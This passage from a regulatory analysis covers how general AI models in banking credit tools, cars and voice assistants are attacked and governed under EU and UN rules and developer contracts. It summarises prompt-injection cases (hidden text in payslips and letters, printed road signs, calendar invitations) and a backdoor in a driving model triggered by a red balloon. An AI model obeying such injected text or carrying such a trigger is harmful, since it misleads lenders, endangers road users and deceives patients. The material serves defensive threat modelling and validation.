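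### What the AI Act adds and leaves out

Annex III of the AI Act lists two financial uses as high-risk: evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Systems for either use must meet Article 15 from December 2027. A bank that builds such a system for its own use, under its own name, is responsible as the provider.

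The list does not cover loans to companies, motor insurance or home insurance. The Annex also expressly excludes AI for detecting financial fraud, even though fraud detection faces deliberate attackers every day. This is because the list concerns harm to people's rights and their access to essential services, and a person refused credit has a clearer claim to protection than a bank that misses a fraud. Banks also have a reason to make fraud detection work because they can lose money to fraud, though that reason is weaker when customers bear part of the loss. The relevant duties for fraud tools come from DORA and the ordinary rules on risk management.

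Credit assessment and fraud detection may be hard to separate within one product. An assistant could read an applicant's income from a payslip and also flag signs of forgery. The bank uses the income figure in a credit decision, so it would be unwise to treat the whole assistant as fraud detection.

The Act accepts some compliance with financial rules as compliance with its own:

| AI Act duty | Does compliance with EU financial rules count? |
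|---|---|
| Provider's quality management | Yes, except for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting |
| Provider's documentation | The bank keeps it with its other financial records |
| Deployer's monitoring | Yes |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No |

A bank with excellent governance must still show separately that its credit tool resists attack. If its yearly DORA test includes manipulated credit applications, the bank can reuse the results as evidence for Article 15 of the EU AI Act. A test that covered only servers and passwords would not be enough.

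### How little anyone has measured

There is little public evidence about attacks on general models used in finance. Results from threat-led tests normally stay with the bank, its testers and the authorities, and banks have little reason to publish how someone deceived them. The supervisory texts list risks or describe procedures but do not give attack success rates.

The closest published result is from Gray Swan's tool-use test, where attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 had a near-zero success rate. This is encouraging for a bank whose assistant moves money. It is much less informative about a credit assistant, because an attacker can succeed by changing one number in a summary the assistant would write anyway. The experiments in which hidden text misled models reading medical images or scientific manuscripts are closer to this attack, though further from banking.

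### A bank validates a credit assistant

In this invented example, an EU bank builds an assistant for personal loans. Applicants upload payslips, bank statements and a letter explaining anything unusual. A general model, which the bank can access only through an API, extracts the monthly income and writes a summary. A conventional scorecard uses the income figure, and a loan officer reads the summary.

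The bank's inventory entry lists the model and its version, the system prompt version, the filters, the company that hosts the model, and the decisions that depend on the output. It also records what the bank doesn't know, such as the training data and whether another model sometimes answers instead.

The bank's development team checks accuracy on old applications for which it knows the true income. It then writes a threat model in which the attacker is an applicant who controls every uploaded document, can apply again under other names, and can practise on the same model because anyone can buy access to it. An attack counts as successful if the model extracts an income more than 10% above the true one.

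A bank can express its pass mark in money, which is harder for a hospital:

expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × share that later checks miss × loss per loan

The team expects 400 attempts a year. It estimates that later checks miss a quarter of the successful ones and that each one missed costs €8,000. If the bank will accept a yearly loss of €40,000, the highest acceptable success rate is 40,000 ÷ (400 × 0.25 × 8,000), or 5%. The team runs 200 different attacks, and four succeed. If those attacks represent what real applicants would try, this result is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

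An independent validator should reject this argument. The formula holds the success rate constant all year, but fraudsters learn. A ring that finds one working text, such as any of the four that succeeded out of 200, will use it in every application. If all 400 attempts then succeed against the model, the expected loss is 400 × 0.25 × €8,000, or €800,000, which is 20 times the limit.

The validator can't ask for a better model, so the changes have to come from the bank. With the applicant's consent, it could get records of salary payments directly from the applicant's current account and have ordinary code compare them with the extracted income. An applicant can put hidden text in a payslip, but would find it much harder to invent a year of salary payments in another bank's records. If the figures differ, a member of staff reads the documents. Injected text could still make a weak application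 sound convincing in the officer's summary, so the bank might show officers the source documents next to the summary, or leave the applicant's letter out of the model's input. The team then repeats the attacks on the whole process, and the validator adds new ones that the team hasn't seen.

After approval, the bank stays on a fixed version if the developer allows it. Every night it runs 20 attacks that failed during validation. If a change in the model or its safeguards raises their success rate to 10%, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one attack succeed on the first night is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The bank needs to add new attacks from time to time, since these 20 only test whether old protections still work.

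The developer may retire the fixed version before the bank has finished testing its replacement. The bank would then have to use a version it hasn't validated or go back to having staff read the payslips. Because DORA requires an exit plan for a service this important, the bank should already know how many staff that would take.

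## Vehicles

A carmaker can't sell a new type of car in the EU, the UK or Japan until a public authority has approved it, whereas a bank can usually start using a credit assistant without its regulator's approval. Only the carmaker can obtain the cybersecurity part of the vehicle approval, so it is responsible for the parts it buys, including any general AI model.

### Who checks a car, and when

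Under type approval, the carmaker submits documents and a sample vehicle to the authority. The authority, or a test laboratory acting for it, checks them against the rules. The authority then issues a certificate that covers every vehicle of that type. Countries that apply the same UN regulation under a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals.

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles already on sale and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Its cybersecurity advice is voluntary, so a car can reach American customers before anyone outside the company has checked how well it resists attack. In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep through its internet-connected entertainment system, and the manufacturer then recalled about 1.4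 million vehicles.

### Bought-in parts under UN Regulation 155

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the main rules on attacks in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). The rules have applied to new types of car in the EU since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency.

A carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding and handling threats. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the carmaker must then assess the risks, add proportionate protection and test whether it works. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the carmaker rated as high. The authority might therefore never test for prompt injection if the carmaker rated it as a low risk.

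The regulation requires the carmaker to identify and manage risks from suppliers, and to collect and verify information through the supply chain. The carmaker's risk assessment must also cover any outside systems that the vehicle interacts with, which would include a general model running on the developer's servers. The authority must refuse approval if it doesn't receive enough information to assess the vehicle's cybersecurity. This gives a carmaker a strong argument when it asks a model developer for attack results, although the developer has no duty to sell to carmakers. A developer that wants to protect trade secrets can instead give the information to the authority in confidence, as the regulation allows suppliers to do.

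Regulation 155 requires "appropriate and sufficient" testing but sets no maximum attack success rate, so the authority has to decide what is enough. Each authority must tell the others which minimum performance levels it applies, at least 14 days before it first grants an approval based on them. The others can comment, and if a disagreement persists, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation. The notified bodies that assess medical devices could use a similar procedure. But the vehicle authorities exchange this information through a secure database, so a model developer may not be able to find out what level its customer has to meet.

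UNECE also lists threats that every carmaker must consider, including information from untrusted sources, compromised parts and entertainment apps that attackers use to reach other systems. The list doesn't include prompt injection or adversarial examples, but carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk". A carmaker could hardly call prompt injection irrelevant if its own supplier has published successful attacks.

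It is harder to tell whether the regulation covers an altered road sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and tape on a sign doesn't touch any component of the car. But the tape does exploit a component, and the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident. An authority could reasonably decide either way.

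At least once a year after approval, the carmaker must report new attacks and confirm that its protections are still effective. It must also fix serious weaknesses within a reasonable time and be able to analyse attempted attacks afterwards. To do this with a hosted model, the carmaker would need contractual access to the developer's logs and a way to switch the feature off while it waits for a better model.

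#### Software updates

UN Regulation 156 requires a software update management system, and NewTec's *UNECE R 155 R 156* describes the identification numbers that link a vehicle's software to its approval. These rules suit software that a carmaker sends to its cars better than they suit a hosted model, because the identification number would stay the same when the developer changed the model on its own servers. Regulation 155 still requires the carmaker to keep its risk assessment current, so the carmaker would have to arrange for the developer to announce such changes or regularly run attack tests itself.

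### The new rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules cover systems that do all the driving under defined conditions, even if they sometimes ask a person to take over. They don't cover driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

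The forum adopted matching requirements under two treaties. Regulation 185, under the 1958 agreement, will bind the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. It is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into national law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play*, 2026).

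Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day unless more than a fifth of them object. The agreement has 62 parties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 objections would stop the regulation. That is unlikely, because the countries that voted in June were unanimous. A UN official told AFP that he expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

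The rules require an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, much like the assurance case that Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues propose for language models. The carmaker must also monitor its vehicles in use and report serious safety events. A co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, expects a clearer path to market for suppliers of control software, cybersecurity products and "lifecycle safety evidence" (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026). Carmakers will also need such evidence from model developers.

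The May 2026 summary by Inside Global Tech gives the safety level as at least that of a competent and careful human driver. This standard is more concrete than the AI Act's "appropriate" level, and an authority can use it to assess how a car behaves under attack. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with stickers on it, so a car that drives on has done worse in that situation. The carmaker could still argue that its car is safer overall because it has fewer ordinary crashes. To judge that argument, the authority would have to estimate how often people will put up deceptive signs, and past traffic data contain little information about that.

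According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts had submitted a first version of their guidance document, along with revisions, by September 2026 and plan at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, so more detail may follow. In the United States, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked in January whether the draft conflicted with federal standards and how it might affect innovation. The country still had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May.

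### What the AI Act adds

Little of the EU AI Act applies directly to vehicles, because they are Section B products. After the July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, the parts that apply to high-risk systems in vehicles are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing, and the Act's final articles, most of which amend other laws. Some rules on supervised trials will also apply, but only once vehicle law includes the high-risk requirements.

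Two of the Act's closing articles are supposed to bring its high-risk requirements, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, into vehicle law. The Commission must take these requirements "into account" when it writes certain detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The European Commission's *Article 109* contains this duty for rules under the EU's general vehicle safety regulation, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces the equivalent for the main type-approval law. The Commission doesn't have to copy the requirements, so it could consider Article 15 and decide that Regulation 155 already does enough.

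No vehicle law adopted by early December 2026 appears to carry over Article 15. The Commission used both powers in March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* sets rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* then added valet parking to the list of systems that can get full type approval. The Commission gives its reasons in each regulation's recitals and does not mention the AI Act there. Both regulations came before 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, so the Commission may not yet have had to consider it.

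The valet parking rules are unusually clear that the manufacturer remains the "sole responsible" party for meeting them, whichever other companies help to operate the system. If the car relies on outside information, such as data from sensors in the car park, the manufacturer must ensure that this information is secure. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The tests include small objects on ramps and other cars crossing the vehicle's path. The authority can add scenarios that the car might meet where it is designed to operate, which could include a misleading sign in a car park.

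### How carmakers and suppliers divide safety work

A modern car contains electronic parts from many companies, so the industry has developed standards for dividing the work of making them safe. These standards are voluntary, but UNECE Regulation 155 cites three of them as examples of what an approval authority's staff should know.

Under clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, a carmaker and a supplier write a cybersecurity interface agreement that records which of them does each task, what information they will share and whom to contact about a vulnerability. The Vehicle Certification Agency recommends this clause to carmakers for managing suppliers. For a general model, the agreement could specify which company tests for prompt injection and how much notice the developer must give of a new version. The agency also warns suppliers that different carmakers may set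 different security requirements. A traditional supplier with ten customers can meet each one's requirements, but a model developer with many thousands of customers will probably offer them all the same terms.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. It lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part that isn't designed for a particular car. For example, the maker of a brake sensor chip doesn't know which car will use it, so the maker assumes a temperature range, a supply voltage and a maximum time within which the car will react to a fault signal. It designs and tests the chip on those assumptions and gives them to its customers. Each carmaker must then verify that the assumptions hold in its own car. If one doesn't, someone has to change the chip or the car.

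ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but misreads a speed sign in low sun. Deliberate attacks come under the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which would apply if the camera misread the sign because someone had put tape on it. A carmaker with separate safety and security teams has to make sure that one of them tests signs that people have altered.

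ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the approach of the two safety standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors or weaknesses in a car's AI components. It calls for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, supported by evidence about data, design and testing. A carmaker can use it to organise its questions about a general model, but still needs the developer to answer them.

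### Whether a general model can be a safety element

A general model seems a natural candidate for a safety element out of context, because its developer also builds it without knowing which product will use it. The developer could state some assumptions that the carmaker could verify in its own car: the model receives only images of a specified size, only the carmaker can write the system prompt, and ordinary code checks every command the model sends.

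The maker of the brake chip can state how often the chip will fail if its assumptions hold, but a model developer can't state how often attacks will succeed, because the rate depends so heavily on the setting. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 did not include road settings. A developer could make a much stronger promise if it assumed that nobody would show the model hostile text, but no carmaker could verify that assumption on a public street, where anyone can put up a sign.

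ISO 26262 also expects a supplier to control changes to the part and assess their effects, which a carmaker can't count on with a hosted model. The carmaker can avoid this problem by downloading a model's weights and running a fixed copy in the vehicle, but it then has to find and fix new weaknesses itself.

The difficulties are smaller when one company or corporate group both trains the general model and adapts it for driving, because it can state assumptions about roads and test them there. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, took this approach with EMMA, a 2024 research model that it built on Google's Gemini.

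A carmaker that buys a model from outside can instead give it no safety task, assume that it might produce any output, and rely on separate, simpler software to keep the car safe. For example, the model might suggest overtaking, but a conventional system blocks the manoeuvre whenever its radar detects a vehicle in the next lane. This works well for obstacles because radar doesn't read signs and so can't be misled by them. It works less well for a wrong speed limit, which the conventional system can catch only if it has an independent source such as a map. ISO 26262 already allows this division, provided that a fault in one part can't disable the other. Under this arrangement, the carmaker is solely responsible for resisting attacks and needs very few promises from the developer.

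### Attacks on models that help drive

In driving, a vision-language model takes in camera images and text, describes the scene and proposes the car's next action. Carmakers and researchers hope its general knowledge will help in rare situations, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. But because such a system can interpret a handwritten detour sign, a false sign could also mislead it.

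In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to speed up. The camera's newer version did not make the mistake. Earlier systems like this one recognised signs but could not read instructions, so an attacker had to make one sign look like another. A vision-language model can read instructions, so an attacker can write them directly to the model.

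In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for wording that would make a model follow a printed sign, and they also adjusted the sign's appearance. In images of driving scenes, the signs changed the decisions of a driving system based on GPT-4o in up to 81.8% of cases. The attack also worked more than 87% of the time when they tested printed signs against a small robotic car that used GPT-4o. This is prompt injection through a camera, and the attacker needs no access to the car or its network.

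*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used altered images instead of readable commands. The researchers had no access to the internals of the models they attacked, so they developed the images using another model. In physical tests with vehicles controlled by a vision-language model, the share of the route completed fell by 61.11%, and one vehicle drove into another that carried the altered pattern.

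An attack can also begin during training. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), Ni and colleagues fine-tuned a driving model on doctored examples so that it would recommend sudden acceleration when a pedestrian held a red balloon. It did so 92% of the time. A carmaker that downloaded such a model could test it on thousands of normal scenes without finding the backdoor. This attack fits the threat of compromised parts on the UN's list. The carmaker's best protection is to know who trained the model and on what data.

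These figures don't estimate how often an attack would work on a car in traffic. GPT-4o is now an old model, the robotic car was small, and the tested systems lacked the radar, maps and independent braking that a careful carmaker would add. The experiments are good evidence that a vision-language model should not have final control over steering or speed, but they reveal little about cars in which it doesn't have that control.

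Even a low success rate could matter, because a sign keeps working after the attacker has left, whereas an attacker who writes to a hospital must send a new letter for every attempt. If 500 cars with the same driving model passed a hostile sign each day and 1% obeyed it, the attack would succeed five times a day. The failures may also be concentrated in certain conditions. If the sign works only at dusk, most of the cars that pass then may obey it within the same half hour. A carmaker's test report should therefore show which conditions produced the failures as well as the overall rate.

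### Voice assistants in the cabin

Most drivers are more likely to encounter a general model in the car's voice assistant than in its driving system. In January 2024, Volkswagen announced that it would add ChatGPT to its assistant. Its own software still handled requests about heating and navigation, and sent ChatGPT only the questions it couldn't answer. Volkswagen stated that ChatGPT had no access to vehicle data. With that design, an injected instruction could make the assistant give a false answer but could not operate the car.

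Carmakers can move this boundary with a software update. When Tesla introduced the chatbot Grok in its cars in July 2025, Grok could not give the car commands. By December, Tesla let it set and change navigation destinations.

Hostile text is more likely to come from something a car assistant reads for the driver, such as a message, a calendar entry or a restaurant's web page, than from the driver. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this kind of attack in a house in *Invitation Is All You Need*. They hid instructions in a calendar invitation, and when the user asked Google's Gemini about upcoming events, it operated the lights, shutters and boiler. A car assistant that reads calendars and controls windows also combines untrusted text with physical controls.

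The table sets out how the danger grows as a carmaker connects an assistant to more of the car.

| What the assistant can control | What an injected instruction could do | A safeguard outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and music | Mislead or distract the driver | Limit long answers while the car is moving |
| Navigation | Send the driver to the wrong place | Show the new destination and ask for confirmation |
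| Windows, doors and seats | Startle the driver or unlock a parked car | Block some commands by speed or location |
| Driver-assistance settings | Turn off a warning or change the following distance | Require the driver to press a physical button |
| Steering, braking and acceleration | Cause a crash directly | Give the assistant no connection to these systems |

In the fourth row, a convenience feature begins to affect safety and may become a safety component under the AI Act. Regulation 155 applies either way, because it covers the cybersecurity of the whole vehicle, whatever the purpose of each part.

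Leaving the last row unconnected requires more than omitting a command from the assistant's menu. In the 2015 Jeep attack, researchers started in the entertainment system and rewrote the software of a chip that could send messages to the brakes and steering. Carmakers now commonly place a gateway between the entertainment network and the one for brakes and steering, and it passes only permitted messages. The gateway is ordinary code, so injected text can't change its rules. However, it would still pass a permitted command, such as a change to the following distance, that the assistant sent because of instructions on a restaurant's web page.

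The carmaker decides which commands to permit, and the model developer may not know what they are. When a carmaker gives an approved assistant a new control that affects the car's cybersecurity, Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to notify the approval authority. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or require further tests. The regulation does not require the carmaker to notify the model developer, so the developer may still be testing the model as a chatbot after the carmaker has connected it to the car's doors.

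## Contracts and liability between developer and product maker

A contract could at least require the carmaker to tell the developer about the doors. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use its models, but not to volunteer that information. Contracts also help determine who pays when an attack succeeds. The large developers' standard terms leave most of that cost with the product maker. New EU liability rules, which cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, let an injured person claim compensation from the developer too. The developer may still be able to recover the money from the product maker under their contract.

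### What the standard terms contain

In May 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, listed 17 June 2025 as the effective date of Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* adds rules for particular uses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) supplement a general services agreement, whose current version dates from 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas shows that this version keeps the main liability limits, but the other details here come from the May 2025 version. Google Cloud has separate terms for its AI services.

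Downloadable models come with a licence instead. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2025 (commercial terms) | January 2026 (agreement); 13 November 2026 (service terms) | 16 July 2026 (service terms); 12 October 2026 (general terms) | January 2004 |
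| Security or robustness | Services come "as is" | Listed security measures; services match their documentation | Customer answers for its safety-filter choices | Software comes "as is" |
| Medical use | Qualified review and disclosure | "Not intended" for diagnosis or treatment | No clinical use; scheduling allowed | No restriction |
| Credit decisions | Qualified review and disclosure | Human review (October 2025 policy) | Human supervision (December 2024 policy) | No restriction |
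| Physical equipment | A person who can stop it; independent safety limits | Customer oversees agents and answers for their actions | No "high-risk activities" | No restriction |
| Does an indemnity cover a successful attack? | No, only intellectual property claims | No, only intellectual property claims | No, only intellectual property claims | No indemnity |
| Notice of model changes | No clause | If an update materially reduces functionality | 12 months before a service ends | None, but a downloaded copy stays the same |

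None of these terms sets a maximum attack success rate. The list of security measures that OpenAI published in 2024 opens with staff log-ins and multi-factor authentication, controls that don't help a model resist injected instructions. The warranty that the services match their documentation may be more useful. If the documentation described an injection filter and the filter was missing, a customer could claim that OpenAI had broken its contract.

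Google disclaims all liability for models that it hosts under separate terms. A firm that rents another developer's model through Google therefore has to rely on that developer's terms for any promise about attacks. Google can also change preview versions of its own services without notice, and it limits its liability for those versions to $25,000 at most.

### Which uses the terms allow

Some of these contracts contain more specific safety rules than Article 15 of the AI Act. Anthropic, for example, classes interpreting a patient's symptoms for triage as high-risk, so a qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. Using the referral tool breaks this rule if booking staff offer appointments in the order it produces, even if nobody attacks the tool. A nurse who reviewed the rankings would satisfy the rule and might also catch some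 manipulated letters.

An earlier policy update from Anthropic applied the high-risk rules only to consumer-facing outputs, so the maker of a tool for hospital staff could have argued that the rules didn't apply. The current policy covers anyone who uses the company's products to make recommendations in high-risk areas.

For equipment that can take high-risk physical actions, Anthropic requires limits, such as on speed, force or dose, that the model can't override. The equipment must also reach a safe state if it loses its connection to the model. A carmaker can take a similar approach by giving a general model no final control and relying on simpler software for safety.

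Google prohibits clinical use of its generative AI services, and any use that a regulator oversees or must approve. Both prohibitions appear under a heading about health care, so they probably don't apply to banks. Google allows scheduling software, and the referral tool's maker might argue that the tool qualifies, but that argument would fail if the tool were a medical device. The tool could breach Google's terms even if it complied with Anthropic's.

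OpenAI's position is less clear. Under its service terms, its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and customers are responsible for obeying the law in any medical use. That reads more like a disclaimer than a ban, and OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for health care. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, marketing that product could weaken an exclusion of medical use.

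### Whether the product maker may attack the model

A product maker may need the developer's permission to run the attack tests that regulators expect. Anthropic's policy forbids customers from intentionally bypassing its guardrails, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without Anthropic's authorisation. The policy allows security testing of systems that a customer operates, but that exception is in a separate section on breaking into computers and networks. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also bans bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations".

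Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests of its services but doesn't let them have a third party run them. Customers may publish results only if they include everything needed to repeat the tests. If attack tests count as benchmarks, the referral tool's maker would need Google's agreement before hiring an outside laboratory to test the model. It also couldn't publish an attack success rate without publishing the attacks.

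The developers probably wrote these clauses to stop misuse and unfair comparisons, and are unlikely to object to a hospital supplier testing its own product. But a breach can lead to suspension, so the maker should get permission in writing. This permission would fit well in the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires for high-risk products.

### Indemnities and liability caps

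An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. All three developers offer one for intellectual property claims, such as a publisher suing a customer over copied text. None promises to pay if an attacker manipulates the model and a patient is harmed.

Customers also indemnify developers, and these indemnities are more likely to apply after an attack than the ones developers give. Anthropic's customers must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its policy. "Inputs" covers whatever a customer or its users submit, so it probably includes a malicious letter that the referral tool sends to the model. The customer indemnity in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is broader and covers claims related to a customer's application.

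Both companies also cap their own and the customer's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and generally exclude indirect losses. The cap does not apply to either side's indemnities, so a product maker could owe the developer far more than the developer could owe it.

The Apache licence has a milder version of the same arrangement. The maker may give a hospital its own warranty, but must then protect the model's contributors against any claims that result from it.

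### Notice of changes

Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of new contract terms, but its commercial terms don't promise notice of a new model or safeguard. Anthropic may also suspend access if its services are at risk or under attack, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension. During a suspension, a hospital that uses the model to sort letters would need staff who could sort them by hand.

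Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer who receives notice of a material loss of functionality has five business days to decide whether to leave. That is long enough to rerun automated attacks but not to validate another developer's model for clinical use. If OpenAI weakens its security measures overall, the five days run from the update, so a customer could lose the right to leave before noticing the change. It is also unclear whether weaker resistance to prompt injection counts as a material loss of functionality when the model can still do the same tasks.

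Google's general terms promise 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, according to ConductAtlas. A 2020 version from Google Cloud made an exception if Google replaced the service with a materially similar one. A new model that did the same work but was easier to manipulate might have counted as materially similar.

### Who can negotiate different terms

A small product maker will usually have to accept the standard terms, but some customers get different ones. Anthropic says it may adapt its use restrictions for certain government customers. Under the terms OpenAI offers through a US government purchasing schedule, later material policy changes bind the customer only if it agrees to them. Large software companies can also negotiate. ServiceNow signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy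 enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). The companies didn't disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether ServiceNow obtained any promise about attacks.

EU financial law also gives banks leverage over developers, because it requires a bank's important technology contracts to include audit rights and other clauses. A developer that wants banks as customers has to offer these terms.

Standard contract terms could help smaller firms by giving them a text to propose. The AI Act's amended Article 25, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the AI Office to publish voluntary terms free of charge, but doesn't require it to and sets no deadline. The Office may recommend terms for a list of supplies that includes "components", which probably covers AI models, although the July 2026 amendment didn't add "AI model" to the list. A large developer could still refuse the terms.

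Public hospitals can use model contract clauses in their agreements with product makers. In March 2025, an expert group supported by the European Commission updated a set of these clauses for public bodies that buy AI, including a version for high-risk systems. If the maker accepts a robustness clause and the developer's terms contain nothing similar, the maker is liable to the hospital under that clause but has no matching contractual claim against the developer.

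### The EU Product Liability Directive

A patient isn't a party to these contracts, but Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU countries have until the same date to pass laws implementing it. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

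The 1985 directive left room for dispute about whether software was a product. Article 4 of the new directive expressly includes it, and the recitals confirm that this covers software used over the internet. The recitals also treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A "component" can be intangible, including a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. A general model behind an API fits this definition well. The recitals give the example of a voice assistant that controls other products, which is similar to the assistants in cars.

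In the *Krone* case of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive's recitals, information is likewise not a product. A developer might therefore argue that its model only supplies information. The comparison with a newspaper is weak for the referral tool, which is software that processes letters and puts patients in order, but somewhat stronger for a chatbot that answers a question about medicines.

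Article 6 limits the directive to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss isn't covered, so neither a person who is wrongly refused a loan nor a bank that lends to a fraudster has a claim under the directive. It is therefore important for clinical and vehicle products but nearly irrelevant to credit tools.

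In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which might have helped with some of those other claims by making it easier to prove fault and causation when an AI system caused harm. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. National law still governs claims based on fault, including most claims against a hospital that used a tool carelessly.

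#### When weak resistance is a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. They must also consider foreseeable use and the effect of other products likely to be used with this one.

A single successful attack doesn't prove that a product is defective. The referral tool's maker could argue that no current language model resists every injected instruction, so nobody is entitled to expect one that does. A patient's lawyer could accept that and still argue that people are entitled to expect the product to include safeguards, such as fixed fields or a nurse's check. The lawyer's argument seems stronger, because the court has to judge the whole tool and these safeguards were available.

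Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, Article 9 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That evidence may show how the maker chose its pass mark. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, a judge may therefore have to decide what level of resistance to attack was "appropriate", years after the maker chose its pass mark. A maker that documented a 20% chance of a successful attack each year would have to explain that figure in court.

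Article 11 provides a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict it. The defence would be hard to use for prompt injection in general, since developers publish their own test failures, but it might work for a wholly new type of attack. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can't escape liability just because the defect arose after the sale, if the defect was caused by its update or by its failure to supply one needed for safety.

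### A manipulated letter delays a diagnosis

Suppose the referral tool goes on sale in 2027. Someone hides an instruction in a patient's letter to make the model rate the case as routine. The model follows the instruction, the patient waits four months, and by then a treatable cancer has spread. The patient has to show that the delay caused at least part of the harm, though the directive lets courts presume causation in some technically complex cases.

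| Whom the patient can sue | Basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Product maker | It manufactured the tool, including its components | The patient must show, or benefit from a presumption, that the tool was defective |
| Model developer | It manufactured a defective component | The developer can blame the tool's design |
| Hospital | National law on medical negligence | The patient usually has to prove fault |
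| Attacker | National law on deliberate harm | Someone has to identify the attacker, who may have no money |

Under Article 13, the attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker or developer owes. The same rule applies to any third party whose act contributed to the harm, and the recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. If the injured patient had planted the instruction, however, a court could reduce or refuse compensation because the claimant was at fault.

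Article 4 also treats the hospital as a manufacturer if its staff built the tool for the hospital's own use. The same applies if the hospital substantially modified the tool outside the original maker's control, for example by letting it accept letters from anyone.

#### The component maker's defence

The developer is liable under Article 8 if the model was defective and made the tool defective. It has a defence under Article 11 if the tool's defect was due to the tool's design or to the maker's instructions to the developer.

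In this example, the developer would point out that it had published successful injection attacks and told customers to have a qualified person review triage, but the maker let the model's rating set the order directly. This is a good defence, and it gives developers a reason to disclose weaknesses, because a maker that has been told about them finds it harder to blame the model.

The defence is weaker if the developer changed something. Suppose the tool resisted this attack when it went on sale, and the developer then removed a filter without telling anyone. The tool's design has not changed, so it is a less convincing explanation for the defect. The maker would need its old test results to show that the attack failed before the change. It might also need the developer's logs to show which model answered the request.

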